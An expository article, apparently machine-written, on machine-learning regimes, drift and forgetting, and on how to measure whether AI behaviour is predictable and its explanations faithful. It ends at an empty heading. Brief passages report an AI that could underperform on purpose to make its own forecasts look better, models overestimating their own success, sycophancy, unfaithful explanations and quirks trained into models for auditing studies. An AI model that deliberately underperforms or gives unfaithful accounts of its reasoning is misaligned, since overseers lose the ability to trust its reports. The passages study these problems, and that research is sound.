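# Predictability and Explainability of Batch, Incremental and Open-Ended Machine Learning

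## The ways a machine can learn, and what it means to predict or explain it

In machine learning, a program works out from examples how to turn an input into an output, so no programmer has to write the rules by hand. The result is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which are called weights in a neural network. Learning means adjusting these values until the model's outputs fit the examples.

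Some models finish learning before anyone uses them. Others keep learning while in use, and some also generate new tasks or designs and learn from those. A system's learning regime is the way it receives data and changes over time. The regime matters to anyone who relies on the system, because someone who understands its behavior this week may be wrong about it next week if it has learned in between. An observer is a person who watches a system and tries to predict what it will do or explain what it did. In some experiments, a predictive model takes this role.

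For example, a model can use a triage nurse's notes on an emergency patient's age, complaint, urgency and means of arrival to estimate whether the patient will need a hospital bed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built such a model from the records of a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. Another hospital that wanted a similar model could train it once and leave it unchanged, update it every month, have it update automatically after every patient, or have it generate its own practice cases.

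### Five learning regimes

Three questions separate the regimes: when the data arrive, what changes in the system, and when the change stops.

| Regime | When data arrive | What changes | When change stops | The triage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | All before training | The weights, during training only | Before use | Learns from two years of records, then stays fixed |
| Incremental | In instalments | The existing model, at each update | Between updates | Takes in last month's patients every month |
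| Online | Singly or in small groups, during use | The existing model, after each arrival | When the stream ends or someone switches learning off | Adjusts after every patient |
| Continual | As a sequence of tasks or changing conditions | The existing model, which should also keep its earlier skills | At no planned point | Learns the winter's patients without losing the summer's |
| Open-ended | Partly from the system itself | The model and its stock of tasks, skills or designs | At no planned point | Invents practice cases and learns from them |

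The rows overlap. Online and continual learning are both kinds of incremental learning, since each builds on a model that already exists, and one system can do both at once. In 2016 Gepperth and Hammer, in *Incremental learning algorithms and applications*, separated batch from online learning by what the algorithm has to work with. A batch algorithm uses all the examples together, in whatever order they came, and can assume that the pattern behind them stays the same. An online algorithm has only the previous model and the newest example:

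M_t = U(M_{t−1}, x_t, y_t)

Here M_t is the model after patient t, x_t is the nurse's notes on that patient, y_t is the correct answer (whether the patient needed a bed) and U is the learning rule. Many algorithms fall between online and batch learning because they update the model after each small group of examples, so there is no sharp boundary. Gepperth and Hammer use "incremental" only for online learning with limited memory, which excludes a system that stores every past example. The table's broader definition includes any update that starts from the existing model.

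A monthly update can therefore mean two things. The hospital may adjust the old model using last month's patient records, which is incremental learning, or it may train a new model on all its records, which is batch learning repeated. Either way, one frozen model (one whose weights no longer change) replaces another, and this is a version update. Williams and colleagues tested fresh models at intervals of three and six months. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) points out that a neural network trained only on new data can lose what it learned before, while frequent retraining on all the data requires very large amounts of storage and computation.

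In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that chooses actions) learns by trial and reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines the continual case as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. This makes continual learning a feature of the problem as well as of the machine. For example, a hospital whose patients and procedures never changed would have little use for continual learning once its model was good enough.

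Open-ended learning, which also has a formal definition, keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites Ring's early account of open-ended development, in which a machine builds more and more complex behaviour out of skills it already has. The triage model with its practice cases would qualify only while the cases stayed new to an observer who could still learn from them. If it merely reshuffled the details of old patients, it would soon produce nothing new.

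### How much of itself a system can change

Another way to sort learning systems is by their power to alter themselves. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, described three grades of self-modification:

- **None.** The system has no memory and treats each input as if someone had just reset it.
- **Partial.** A fixed learning algorithm changes the system's data or knowledge, such as its weights or rules.
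- **Total.** The system can rewrite any part of its own code, including the learning algorithm.

Few working systems reach the total grade, because systems at that grade become very unstable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention that some evolutionary programs may reach it, namely those whose rules of evolution can also evolve.

The grade can differ between training, validation and deployment, so each regime has a grade for each phase. The batch triage model modifies itself partially in training and not at all in use. The monthly model returns to partial modification at each update, although if the hospital's engineers run the update, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would count at least some of it as modification from outside. They also warn that a late change of either kind may invalidate earlier testing. Online and continual learners stay at the partial grade while they are in use. So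 does an open-ended learner that invents its own practice cases but studies them with a fixed algorithm, which an observer can still read in full. It reaches the total grade only if it can rewrite that algorithm too.

The lowest grade requires more than fixed weights, since it also rules out memory. Many of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have frozen weights and do not meet that condition. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets the company's Claude models create, reread, update and delete files that persist from one session to the next. The weights are the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but Tuesday's answer may depend on a note from Monday. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps a library of its own written skills, gives the arrangement as a formula:

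π(a | s, M_t) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M_t) · p(a | s, c)

In this formula, M_t is the memory at time t. The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. On the right, μ is the probability that the agent retrieves the stored item c, and p is the probability that the frozen language model then chooses action a. p does not depend on time, but the agent's behaviour still changes because its memory changes.

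Memory can have a large effect on a frozen model's performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models a memory store and ran them through the same 97 simulated banking requests four times. After each failed attempt, the model saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate was 0.248 without the memory and 0.397 with it. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Because the feedback was free of errors and the requests were repeated, the results are better evidence of remembering a solved case than of handling a new one. Memory can also do harm. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights can quietly become less reliable as their stored notes drift across sessions.

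The regimes therefore form a continuum. A frozen model that writes notes to itself falls somewhere between the batch model and the online one, and on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' scale it looks like a case of partial self-modification. An observer has to know whether the weights are fixed and whether anything else that shapes the output carries over from one use to the next.

### Drift and forgetting

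The hospital cannot train its model just once, because the data change over time. This is generally called concept drift, and it covers two kinds of change. The first is a change in the inputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, gives the example of health policy that reduces smoking and so changes which patients turn up. The second is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, as when a new hospital procedure leads to different outcomes for patients who look just like earlier ones. Gepperth and Hammer call the first virtual concept drift and the second real concept drift. Zhou calls the first covariate shift and uses "concept drift" only for the second. Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" more loosely, for changes in a model's performance.

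At the Perth hospital, drift made a fixed model's bed forecasts less accurate, though the model still ranked patients well. Williams and colleagues trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from the following six years. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen discharged one was 0.860 on the training records and averaged 0.875 afterwards. Its forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need were almost exactly right on the training records, but they were off by an average of 7.42 beds a day over the six years. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, though it still grew with time. This is one hospital, with a pandemic in the middle of the test period, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. The frozen model would have given the same answer to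 the same notes throughout, even though how far the hospital could trust that answer changed.

Updating the model is the obvious remedy, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on a new task or a new kind of data. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the finding to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and explains that as the weights adapt to new tasks, they overwrite the representations that solved the old ones. A triage model that updates on a January full of influenza may get worse at judging broken hips, though nothing about broken hips has changed. The problem has not gone away with larger models, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still calls it a persistent challenge.

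Learning systems face a trade-off between adapting quickly and retaining old knowledge, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Meinert and colleagues add two further problems in continual learning. Loss of plasticity means that earlier learning gradually leaves the system less able to learn anything new. The stability gap is a sharp drop in performance on old tasks during a transition, followed by a recovery, so a test taken during the drop gives a misleading picture. They also note that a system can look stable by replaying all its past data or keeping a separate model for each task, but its storage or computing needs then keep growing. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), written memory only moves the dilemma from the weights to the notes, where duplicate and conflicting entries interfere with each other when the agent looks something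 up.

### Three forms of continual learning

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends on what the model has to work out for itself. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three forms. In its notation, X is the inputs, Y is the possible answers within one context, and C is the contexts, meaning the different tasks or conditions the data come from.

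In **task-incremental learning** (X × C → Y), a model learns a series of distinct tasks, and it is always clear which one it must perform. The triage model might learn to forecast admissions and later to forecast length of stay, with the nurse specifying the forecast in each request. The hospital could prevent forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each task. The difficulty is using what is learned on one task to improve performance on the others.

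**Domain-incremental learning** (X → Y) means solving the same problem under changing conditions. For example, the model still predicts whether a patient needs a bed, but patients now also come from a second town, and nothing on the form shows which town a patient is from. No model design rules out forgetting in this setting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models at Bosch that predict maintenance needs and had to work across 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration.

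In **class-incremental learning** (X → C × Y), the list of possible answers grows. The triage model first learns to tell "home" from "ward", later learns "intensive care" and "transfer", and must then choose among all four. It is very difficult to train neural networks to distinguish classes that never appeared together in training, especially when storing old examples is not allowed.

These differences also matter to an observer. With a separate network for each task, updating one network leaves the others unchanged, so earlier observations of the others still hold. When all the cases share the same weights, any update may change any answer.

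### What it will do now, and what it will do later

An observer can ask what the triage model will do with this patient now, or what it will do with such a patient in six months, after it has learned more. For a frozen model without memory, both questions have the same answer, apart from any randomness in how it produces its output. For a model that learns in use, the answers can differ. The answer now is M_t(x), and the answer at a later time T is M_T(x). To work out M_T(x), the observer needs the present model, the learning rule and every example that will arrive in between. The hospital may have the present model and the learning rule in full, but it cannot have the future examples because those patients have not fallen ill yet.

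The system can also influence its own future data. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learner's current behavior determines which situations it meets, and so what it can learn from next. A triage model could have a similar effect. If its forecasts lead managers to open more beds, doctors may admit more patients, and those admissions become new training examples. An open-ended learner also writes some of its own examples. Even an observer who knows every line of the learning algorithm may then have no quicker way to find out what the system will become than to run it.

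### Predicting without explaining, and explaining without predicting

Predictability is how well an observer with given resources can say beforehand what a system will do, or whether it will succeed or do harm. Explainability is how far someone can give a true account of why the system behaves as it does, in a form the observer can use. People tend to conflate the two. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that people who want to understand a system partly want to know what it will do next.

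People can explain what a machine does without being able to predict it, or the reverse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination. Engineers might find from the logs that, say, low sun had blinded a camera. That explanation would be correct, but it would come too late to help anyone predict the failure.

The same work gives an example of prediction without explanation, using six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. For one of them, a simple curve based only on how winding the road is predicts quite well where the car will succeed. A passenger could use the curve to choose which roads to avoid, but it contains nothing about the car's cameras or software and so doesn't explain why bends are a problem. The failures of two other systems follow no such simple pattern, which makes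 them worse for a passenger who wants to know beforehand whether a trip will go well.

The observer in that example only needs to predict success, not every turn of the wheel. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such measurable outcomes validity indicators, and predicting them is often more sensible than predicting the details. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech wants to be surprised by the wording, but would like to know beforehand that the speech will not be offensive.

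A true explanation of one case can improve prediction if it also applies to others. Engineers who know that the low sun caused the robot's failure can expect trouble on the next bright evening. That prediction is sound only while the robot still has the flaw, and a robot that learns in use may have lost it by then or picked up another.

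## How to measure whether a system is predictable

How predictable a system is depends partly on who is predicting it. A self-driving car that has trouble with bends is more predictable to a passenger who knows this than to one who knows only the car's average record. Any measure of predictability therefore has to specify what the observer is predicting, how far ahead, and with what resources.

### The lowest error an observer could reach

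*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds these choices into a definition of unpredictability, Q:

Q = min_{p̂ ∈ F_b} E[ S( p̂(V_{t+h} | H_{≤t}), v ) ]

V is the validity indicator, for example whether the triage model is right about a patient. H_{≤t} is the history up to time t, which includes the cases, systems and users, and how earlier cases turned out. The horizon, h, is how far ahead the observer looks. A predictor, p̂, turns the history into a probability for each possible outcome, and S is a penalty based on these probabilities and the actual outcome, v. E is the average over all possible histories and outcomes.

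F_b is the family of predictors that the observer can use within a budget b, which may limit computing power, memory, time or data. The formula uses the predictor in that family with the lowest average penalty. Unpredictability is the error that remains with that predictor.

The same system can be more predictable when the predictor has more resources. Two of the six hypothetical self-driving cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* fail depending on both bends and fog. A predictor that can use only one of these features predicts their failures poorly, while one that uses both predicts them well.

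### Scoring a forecast

The penalty S should be a proper scoring rule, so that an observer gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability and has no reason to exaggerate. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A perfect predictor says 0.7 every time, and its expected Brier score is

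0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If the observer states a probability p, the expected score is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². Lower scores are better, so the best answer is the honest one, 0.7, which scores 0.21, compared with 0.25 for "fifty-fifty" and 0.30 for "certainly heads". Using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would not be a proper rule. The honest answer would then have an expected score of 0.42 and "certainly heads" only 0.30, so the observer would do best by claiming to be certain when they are not.

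The remaining 0.21 comes from the coin, not from the observer's ignorance. A language model that picks its words partly at random can leave a similar remainder. If a system has no randomness, an observer with unlimited resources could in principle reach zero, but finding the perfect predictor may be far too hard in practice.

Brier scores are hard to compare between systems with different success rates. If a model is right 95% of the time, an observer who gives every case a 95% chance of success scores 0.0475 without knowing which cases will fail. If the model is right half the time, an observer who gives every case a 50% chance scores 0.25. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors of language models' success, therefore adds other measures. One is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than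 a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A good predictor should also be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases it gives a 90% chance of success do succeed. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the observer who always says "95%" is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Why a system that always fails is perfectly predictable

If the triage model were wrong about every patient, an observer could predict "wrong" each time and get a perfect Brier score of 0. Predicting "right" each time would get the same score if the model were always right. Low unpredictability alone therefore doesn't show that a system works well, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes looking for systems that combine it with high validity.

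Even a very simple system can make errors that are hard to predict. Suppose the triage model answered "home" for every patient. Anyone could predict its output, but to predict which answers were wrong, an observer would have to work out which patients needed a bed, which is the task the model was meant to do.

A user needs a set of cases in which the system works and the observer knows that it works. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this the validity envelope, and defines it as the largest part of the range of cases in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's loss is at most σ. A hospital might set ω at 95% and σ at a Brier score of 0.05, and find that the model meets both conditions for young patients with minor injuries. It could then use the model for those patients and leave the others to its doctors. The model that always fails has no validity envelope at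 any useful level of ω.

Pacchiardi and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test. A predictor estimates a language model's chance of success on each question without seeing its answer. The user then rejects the questions with the lowest estimates until the error rate on the rest falls below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. The share of questions left is the predictably valid region. In their worked example, System A answers 66% of questions correctly and System B 50%, but System B has the larger predictably valid region because its predictor is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.029 against 0.132 for System A's.

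*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, reformatted data. Even a cautious rule, which rejected only the cases with a predicted chance of success below 1%, avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

### How knowledge of a system ages

The formula for unpredictability describes the best predictor an observer could have. To follow a particular observer over time, we can use the two-time loss, ℓ(t,T), which is the observer's error in predicting what the system does at time T after watching it up to time t. The horizon is h = T − t.

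Suppose a nurse watches the triage model and predicts, for each new patient, whether its answer will be right. The table gives invented Brier scores for the nurse's predictions about a frozen model and about one that keeps learning.

| The nurse has watched until | Frozen model, month 7 | Frozen model, month 12 | Learning model, month 7 | Learning model, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
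| Month 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Month 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

With the frozen model, the loss depends only on how much the nurse has seen. What she learned by month 3 is as useful in month 12 as in month 7. With the learning model, the loss also depends on how old her knowledge is. After six months of watching, she predicts month 7 fairly well, but her score for month 12 is worse than that of someone who watched the frozen model for a single month. Even her forecast for month 7 is slightly less accurate because some of what she saw came from earlier versions of the model.

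The frozen columns apply only if the inputs and their correct answers also stay stable. With drift like that at the Perth hospital, a nurse's knowledge of a frozen model would become outdated too.

Watching longer can lower the loss, and a good explanation may too. The formal definition of open-ended learning also uses these two times. The studies in the rest of this section show how well different observers predict fixed models, which is easier than predicting a system that changes.

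### How well people predict language models

Few people test a language model systematically before relying on it. They try a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. They illustrate its importance with two imaginary models. One can only do arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it may give its user more wrong answers, because someone who sees it solve multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all of mathematics.

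To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked people in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to have an effect.

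They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it in place of people to compare eight models. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever its chance of being right seemed above 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For a user who demanded 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. That small gap weakens the evidence, as does the use of BERT's estimates of what people would think.

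*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. The study gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT's successes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. The study then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected fewer successes on harder problems. The slope was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person (−0.32 against −0.65), but the correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero.

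Experience did not reliably correct the mistake. In another of their experiments, participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The problems came in two sets, marked by colour. Humans did better on one set (78% against the AI's 66%) and the AI did better on the other (66% against 23%). By the end, 55% of participants assigned both sets correctly when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that an observer's loss need not fall much with more observation if the observer starts with the wrong idea of the system.

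*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The harder people expected an item to be, the more often the models failed. The contrast with Dreyfuss and Raux may come from the range of the tasks. The addition problems used numbers of one to a hundred digits, a much wider spread than a set of school problems.

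Even so, users could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions, because nearly all the models made mistakes on the easiest items. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mostly on medium and hard ones. Later models were also less likely to avoid a question, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an early model would have produced something that was plainly not an answer. In a second test, people judged the models' outputs and often accepted wrong answers as correct. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are straightforward to check, came close to being safe. This test measured checking rather than prediction, because people had already seen the outputs.

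Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a 2024 test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's success only slightly better than by guessing. All these models are now old and their error rates are out of date, but the way people make such predictions may have changed less. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants read the instructions that would govern a chatbot and predicted its character. Their predictions correlated positively with the measurements for all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. However, participants overestimated the chatbot's desirable traits and underestimated its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, by about four tenths of a standard deviation.

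*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people would bid less to use an AI tool after it made mistakes on easy tasks than after mistakes on hard ones, on the hypothesis that easy mistakes would make the tool seem less predictable. The kind of mistake affected how well people thought the tool would perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. An effect on reliance appeared mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. People's expectations of a system may therefore need to be measured separately from their reliance on it.

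Average performance is a poor guide for any of these users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that answer one prompt correctly and then give an equally confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Someone with a particular question needs to know how reliable the system is on similar questions, and a few tries may tell them very little about that.

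### Whether a system can predict itself

A language model can also estimate its own chance of success. In the GPT-3 experiment, the models' estimates were somewhat better than those of a small separate predictor. For the largest version, the Brier scores were 0.096 for the model and 0.125 for the predictor. But to get the model's own estimates, the user had to run it on every case, including those it was bound to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a system's goals can conflict if it has to both perform well and predict its own performance well, because it could improve its forecasts by performing worse.

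Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, prompted models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved from version to version.

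The researchers then tested whether experience helped. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and deducting a dollar for failure, and chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. On average, a model with perfect knowledge of itself would earn 50 cents per offer, and one that accepted everything would earn nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start. Most of the gain came from turning down more work, and they became only slightly better at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't.

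Working through a longer task could make models worse at predicting their own success. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs and estimated their chances after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Barkan and colleagues note that later models could improve quickly.

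A model might also predict things about itself other than success. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models whether they would refuse a question, whether they would find it difficult and what associations they would produce. The models generally predicted these poorly, and larger ones were not consistently better.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. Llama3-70B was trained to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was trained to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so predicting "right" every time would have scored about the same. The paper did find the same lack of advantage in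 other tests, including some in which the predictor also saw the answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons might miss a real difference because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models in their study agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so internal signs that one model will succeed also predict another's success. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's internal states as it read each question, then looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, a model's own states predicted its success better than another model's did, by about 5%. In mathematics, they still had no advantage. A model's internal states thus seem to hold a little private information about what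 it can recall, although an observer needs access to those states to use it.

### Predictors trained on test results

The remaining option is to train a separate model on records of where a system succeeded and failed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one that people can also interpret. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by what they require, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a predictor to estimate that model's chance of answering a question correctly from these ratings alone.

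On the kinds of question it had trained on, the predictor had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for an observer who knew only a model's average score. Its stated probabilities were off by about one percentage point. A language model trained on the full text of the questions ranked successes above failures as well as the predictor did, but it was less well calibrated and took 300 hours to train for each system, while the predictor took four seconds.

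The predictor did worse on less familiar questions. Its AUROC was 0.81 for kinds of task that were not in its training data and 0.75 for new benchmarks, where its calibration error also rose to about four percentage points. Most of the drop on new benchmarks came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and were the newer kind in the sample. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the training questions and expect broader data to reduce it. For now, a hospital or company should test such a predictor on its own cases before using it.

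Records from other systems can also help. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor on the results of eight language models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on the results of a single model, using the same amount of data. The shared predictor was more accurate on all eight models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. It also worked on models outside its training set, including a larger reasoning model, but it worked less well on new sets of questions until the researchers recalibrated it on a small sample of them. Since this predictor used both the question and the answer as input, it could help a user decide whether to trust an answer, but not whether to ask the question in the first place.

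## How to measure whether an explanation works

An observer may have an explanation of why a system gave a certain answer, as well as a record of the system's successes and failures. A good explanation should help the observer predict the system better, and researchers can measure the improvement by comparing predictions made with and without it.

### The simulation test

Simulatability is an observer's ability to predict a system's output on a given input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces its use as a test of explanations to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017).

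Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations of its triage model help its nurses understand the model. A nurse looks at some past patients and the model's answer for each. She then reads the notes on 100 new patients and predicts whether the model will answer "bed" or "home" for each. Later she does the same for another 100 patients, but this time she also sees an explanation of each past answer. The researchers run the model on all the new patients and count how many of her predictions match in each set. She has to predict the model's answer even where she thinks it is wrong, so the test measures her knowledge of the model rather than medicine.

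Say she gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points. Since she made 30 mistakes without the explanations, they removed 9 out of 30. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without) = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observer. Dividing by the room for improvement makes it easier to compare observers. A nurse who rose from 90 to 93 would also score 0.30, although she gained only 3 points. The score becomes unstable when the observer hardly needs help, because for someone who starts at 98 out of 100, one more correct prediction adds 0.5 to the score.

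The test can go wrong if the observer has to predict the same case that the explanation is about. An explanation that begins "he needs a bed because" reveals the answer. This is one reason many researchers ask the observer to predict a different case.

### Using one answer to predict another

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguished two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of the input. For example, the triage model predicts that an 81-year-old with chest pain will need a bed, and the explanation is her age. The nurse must then predict the model's output for a 45-year-old with otherwise identical notes.

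Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer, counting only questions where the explanation supports an inference. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

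One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by measuring precision, the share of readers' predictions that matched the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also checked whether the measure could detect bad explanations by making a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But it didn't test how well readers predicted the answers without explanations. Some of the 80% may have come from what they would have guessed anyway, which is why Mayne and colleagues subtract a baseline.

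The choice of related questions also affects the result. If the new question is almost the same as the old one, the observer can succeed by repeating the old answer. If it is too different, the observer needs information that the explanation was not meant to cover. Mayne and colleagues cite a model that correctly answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives the explanation that it compared their weights. To predict whether it would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer must also know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

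### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, and plausible if people find it correct and coherent, even if it is unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was true and relevant, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted a yes. Across their tests, an explanation's precision (how often it led people to predict the model's other answers correctly) did not correlate with its plausibility (how convincing people found it). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not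 make the explanations more informative.

An explanation must be usable as well as faithful. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything. A low score in a simulation test can therefore mean that the explanation was unfaithful or that the observer couldn't use it. A high score doesn't prove faithfulness, because an explanation that misstates the reason for an answer can still help the observer by supplying background.

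### Changing the supposed cause

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. In one common design, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

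Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow such hints less often, leaving less to measure. Hints are also a narrow case, because the researchers plant the cause and so already know it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and searched for its causes. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B was asked to describe a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its description gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error. When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

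An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each odd behaviour. For their tests, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. They trust these measured changes but expect many of the explanations that the agent wrote from them to be partly wrong or incomplete. They also tried to filter out edits that changed several things at once.

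They then used the experiments to test three tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two as cause and effect. One tool's descriptions did so explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

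Similar tools had helped in earlier studies, where investigators had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out because it has no source in the conversation, while the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the text. Their result covers only tools that read internal activity. They did not let the predictor alter that activity, since this would have come close to running the experiment.

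### What people gain from explanations

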